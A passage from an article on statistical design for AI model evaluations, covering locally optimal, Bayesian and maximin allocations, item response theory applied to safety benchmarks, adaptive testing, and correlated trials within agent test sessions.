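In a logistic model, A can therefore be worse than B by the same amount in log-odds on every kind of prompt, while the difference in failure rates is a hundred times larger on hard prompts than on easy ones. To find the difference that users will see, the evaluator has to convert the log-odds for each kind of prompt into a rate and then average the rates. Averaging the log-odds first gives the wrong answer. In the example where A fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 31% of the hard ones that make up a tenth of the total, the average log-odds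 correspond to a failure rate of 1.5%, but the true average is 4%.

Log-odds also have no finite estimate when a sample contains no failures. This is a worse version of the problem that small counts cause for ordinary confidence intervals.

### Locally optimal, Bayesian and maximin designs

The best design depends on the unknown failure rates, so the simplest way to choose one is to guess the rates and use the design that is best for that guess. Such a design is called *locally optimal*, an idea that Yang and colleagues credit to Chernoff in 1953. It is best only if the guess is right. All the splits above are locally optimal, because they are based on assumed rates of 4% and 2%. The guess can come from a pilot, but small pilots carry risks.

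For a *Bayesian* design, the evaluator replaces the single guess with a range of possible values, gives each a probability, and chooses the design that performs best on average. Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, uses the Bayesian version of D-optimality, which averages the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix. If only one contrast matters, averaging its variance is simpler.

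To choose a *maximin* design, the evaluator needs a range of possible values but not their probabilities, and picks the design whose lowest precision over that range is highest. This can give too much weight to values for which every design is imprecise. To avoid that, the evaluator can choose a *maximin-efficient* design by comparing each design, at every possible value, with the best design for that value, and picking the one whose lowest relative efficiency is highest. Kao, Majumdar and colleagues (2013), in *Maximin and maximin-efficient event-related fMRI designs under a nonlinear model*, computed both kinds for brain scans. The maximin-efficient designs took much longer because the researchers first had to find locally optimal designs. With three types of stimulus, there were 5,984 of these, and finding them took about 46 hours.

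The calculation is easy with two models, A and B. Suppose B's failure rate is 2%, and A's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, an average of 4%. The table shows how many of the 3,000 trials each approach gives to A.

| Design | For the difference in rates | For the difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Locally optimal for 4% | 1,750 | 1,250 |
| Bayesian, lowest average variance | 1,741 | 1,549 |
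| Maximin | 1,937 | 1,754 |
| Maximin-efficient | 1,592 | 1,408 |

The Bayesian design for estimating the difference in rates is almost the same as the locally optimal one. At low failure rates, p(1 − p) is nearly proportional to p, so the average variance is close to the variance at the average rate. The variance of the log-odds is roughly proportional to 1/p, so the possibility of a 1% rate dominates the average on that scale. The worst case for the maximin design is a 7% failure rate for A on the rate scale and a 1% failure rate for A on the log-odds scale.

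The maximin-efficient design is at least 95% as efficient as the best design for A's true rate, so it needs at most about 5% more trials. An equal split is at least 92% efficient on either scale and requires no calculation, so with two models the more elaborate methods gain very little.

### Items that every model passes or fails

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human examinations, applies the logistic model to individual test questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used it on eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, with one answer from each model to each item. In their version, the probability that a model passes an item is

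P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. One answer provides information about θ equal to

a²P(1 − P)

This is the logistic weight again, multiplied by a². An item the model passes half the time provides about 13 times as much information as an equally discriminating item it passes 98% of the time, and 250 times as much as one it passes 99.9% of the time. An item that every model passes or every model fails provides no information about how the models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items and unanswered ones, reducing the total from 5,255 to 5,067.

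Using only the informative items, like grading only the disagreements, works for comparing models but not for estimating absolute failure rates. If every model passes 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and model A fails 40 of the other 100, its failure rate is 4% on the whole benchmark but 40% on the informative items.

*Computerized adaptive testing* also uses the formula to choose the items. A program repeatedly estimates θ from the answers so far and gives the model the most informative remaining item. With about ten items, this method estimated the full scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4% to 21%. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. On a combined score for all eight, random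 selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

The advantage probably shrinks because a random sample's error keeps falling as the sample grows, while an adaptive test is also affected by any error in the fitted curves. The formula assumes that one ability explains a model's results, which seems only partly true here. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%.

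Fitted values of a are unreliable too, because an item that happens to separate the tested models perfectly appears to have unlimited discrimination. To measure this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model separately to two halves of their language models and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. In the other half, those items kept on average only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Without such a correction, an evaluator who uses results from a small group of models to pick the most informative items will pick some that only looked informative by chance.

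An optimal design can also leave out whole groups because their results are nearly certain. Yang and colleagues plan a study of 200 people from a population of 5,000, divided into six groups by sex and age. They assume that the treatment works for 50% of people in one group, 95% in three groups and 99.75% in the last two. The A-optimal design samples nobody from the last two groups, although they contain 2,000 of the 5,000 people. The logistic model predicts their results from the other four groups, assuming that the effects of sex and age add up on the log-odds scale.

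In simulations where that assumption was true, this design predicted outcomes for people outside the sample better than random or proportional sampling did. But an evaluator who copied it would run no tests on the prompts that a model is expected to handle almost perfectly, which may be most of its real use, and so would not find out if that expectation was wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that the design depends on the assumption, and that a design based on a model with a separate parameter for every group would sample every group. Neyman allocation for the overall average would also give about 23 of the 200 places to the two near-certain groups.

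### How much precision a linear design loses

When an evaluator compares two models, the loss from an equal split depends on how far apart their failure rates are. If A's rate is 4%, an equal split needs 3% more trials than the best split when B's rate is 2%, 26% more when it is 0.4%, and 66% more when it is 0.04%. These figures are the same whether the evaluator compares rates or log-odds, although the best split gives more trials to A for rates and to B for log-odds.

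In one experiment with several factors, planning as if the model were linear lost about 10% in efficiency. Chau, Segers and colleagues (2026), in *cvxoptdes*, a guide to a software package for planning experiments, use an 18-run experiment on defects in semiconductor wafers. They model the number of defects with a Poisson distribution, which also closely describes the number of failures in a batch of trials when failures are rare. The original plan was a *central composite design*, a standard layout for fitting curved surfaces. A D-optimal design that treated the model as linear was 4.3% more efficient than the original, and a locally optimal design was 15% more efficient. The linear design captured less than a third of the possible gain, but the locally optimal design was only about 10% more efficient than the linear one. Even this advantage depends on the fitted values from the original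 experiment being exactly right, as Chau and colleagues acknowledge.

Yang and colleagues report a loss of similar size for defects in soldered circuit boards. The original experiment tested three boards at each of 16 settings. In simulations with 48 boards, an A-optimal allocation reduced the typical error of the estimated effects by about 10%, an improvement that would otherwise take roughly 23% more boards. In a model that included interactions between factors, the original design was 88.3% as efficient as the best one and did slightly better than the A-optimal design in one simulation with 500 boards. These simulations also treated the assumed parameter values as true, which favours the locally optimal design.

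The largest reported gain over the D-optimal design was about 30%, in the study with six groups, for a model with a separate parameter for each group. The D-optimal design in that case is an equal split. The variance formula predicts a gain of only about 9% at the same point, and small samples probably explain much of the difference. With about 33 people in each group, there is a 49% chance that the treatment works for everyone in at least one of the three groups with a 95% success rate, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. The A-optimal allocation reduces that chance to about 28% by sampling more people from those groups. For rare failures, avoiding samples with no failures may matter more than fine adjustments based on the formula.

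A locally optimal design is chosen for assumed parameter values, which may be wrong. Idais examined a logistic model with one adjustable factor x between 0 and 1, assuming success rates of 95.3% at x = 0 and 99.75% at x = 1. The locally optimal design puts half the trials at x = 0 and half at x = 0.675. When the two parameters were uncertain by about 0.6 on the log-odds scale, this design was more than 99.99% as efficient as the Bayesian design, which accounts for the uncertainty. It was still 93% to 94% as efficient when the uncertainty was about 2.9. In one version, that much uncertainty allowed the success rate at x = 0 to be anywhere from 12% to 99.97%. These efficiencies are averages over the possible parameter values, so the loss could be much larger for some values.

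Idais did not test the linear design, which puts half the trials at each end of the range, but the same formulas give its efficiency. If the assumed values are exactly right, it is about 91% as efficient as the locally optimal design. Ignoring the logistic curve therefore requires about 9% more trials in this example, close to the increase from a very uncertain guess.

None of these experiments involved language models, and the examples are too few to establish a general rule. Together with the calculation for two models, they suggest that an evaluator loses little by using equal allocation when the highest failure rate is only a few times the lowest. When rates differ a hundredfold, adjusting the allocation is worthwhile even if it is based on rough guesses of the rates.

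### Nonlinear responses in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers face a similar question because their linear models ignore saturation, in which the second of two closely spaced stimuli produces a smaller response than it would alone. Friston and colleagues estimated saturation from one dataset and recalculated the efficiency of designs with different gaps between stimuli. Henson reports that the linear calculation was too optimistic at every gap below ten seconds, but the error was small until the gap fell to one or two seconds. Saturation limited the advantage of short gaps without eliminating it, and the best gap could still be as short as one second.

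*Optimizing cognitive neuroscience experiments for separating event-related fMRI BOLD responses* (2023) found a similar threshold of about two seconds in simulations. This is weak confirmation, because the simulations used a model of saturation that Friston and colleagues had developed.

A different nonlinearity caused much larger losses. The 2013 study by Kao and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about when the brain's response starts and when it peaks. *Block designs*, which alternate runs of stimuli with runs of rest, do well under linear models that assume a known response. When the timing was unknown, they were very imprecise for some of the possible responses, because they provide little information about the response's shape. The best maximin-efficient designs were at least 83% as efficient as the ideal design for every response considered.

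Kao and colleagues also reject locally optimal designs for brain scans because one sequence of stimuli has to work for every part of the brain under study, and the response varies between parts. Similarly, a benchmark has to work for many models. Items that are most informative about a model that fails 30% of the time may provide little information about one that fails 0.1% of the time.

### Dependence between trials in one session

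The logistic curve changes how much information each trial provides, but the information from independent trials still adds up. Dependence between trials is a separate problem that affects both linear and logistic models. Henson notes that 100 brain scans are rarely 100 independent observations, so scanning more often adds less information than the same number of independent observations would.

Tests of AI agents can have the same problem if many trials share a session, such as one copy of a simulated computer system with the same faults and settings. The formula for prompts that share a template applies here too. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.05, a session of 20 trials gives as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 10, independent trials. Adding more trials to the session can never raise this above 1/0.05, or 20.

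Dependence also changes which design is best. With 150 sessions of 20 trials, the evaluator could test one model in each session or test both models ten times in every session. Suppose a session that is unusually difficult for one model is equally difficult for the other, so that results from different models in the same session also have a correlation of 0.05.

| 1,500 trials per model | Standard error, A's rate | Standard error, difference |
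|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 0.51 points | 0.62 points |
| One model in each session | 0.71 points | 0.87 points |
| Both models in each session | 0.61 points | 0.61 points |

Running both models in each session removes the session's effect from the difference between their failure rates, much as testing them on the same items removes the effect of item difficulty. Each model's estimated failure rate also becomes more precise, because its trials are spread over twice as many sessions.

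Chau and colleagues give an example with three treatments and six blocks of two measurements. Three blocks each use one treatment twice, and the other three each use two different treatments. If measurements within a block are independent, giving every measurement equal weight is D-optimal. If they are strongly correlated, the best design shifts weight to the blocks with two treatments, because only those allow treatments to be compared within a block.

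These calculations assume that one trial does not affect the next. If an agent keeps its memory or files between tasks, an early failure can make later failures more likely, and the measured failure rate then depends on the order and number of tasks. Changing the allocation can't correct for that. The evaluator has to reset the system after each trial or, if real users will also run long sessions, treat each session as one trial and estimate how often sessions fail.
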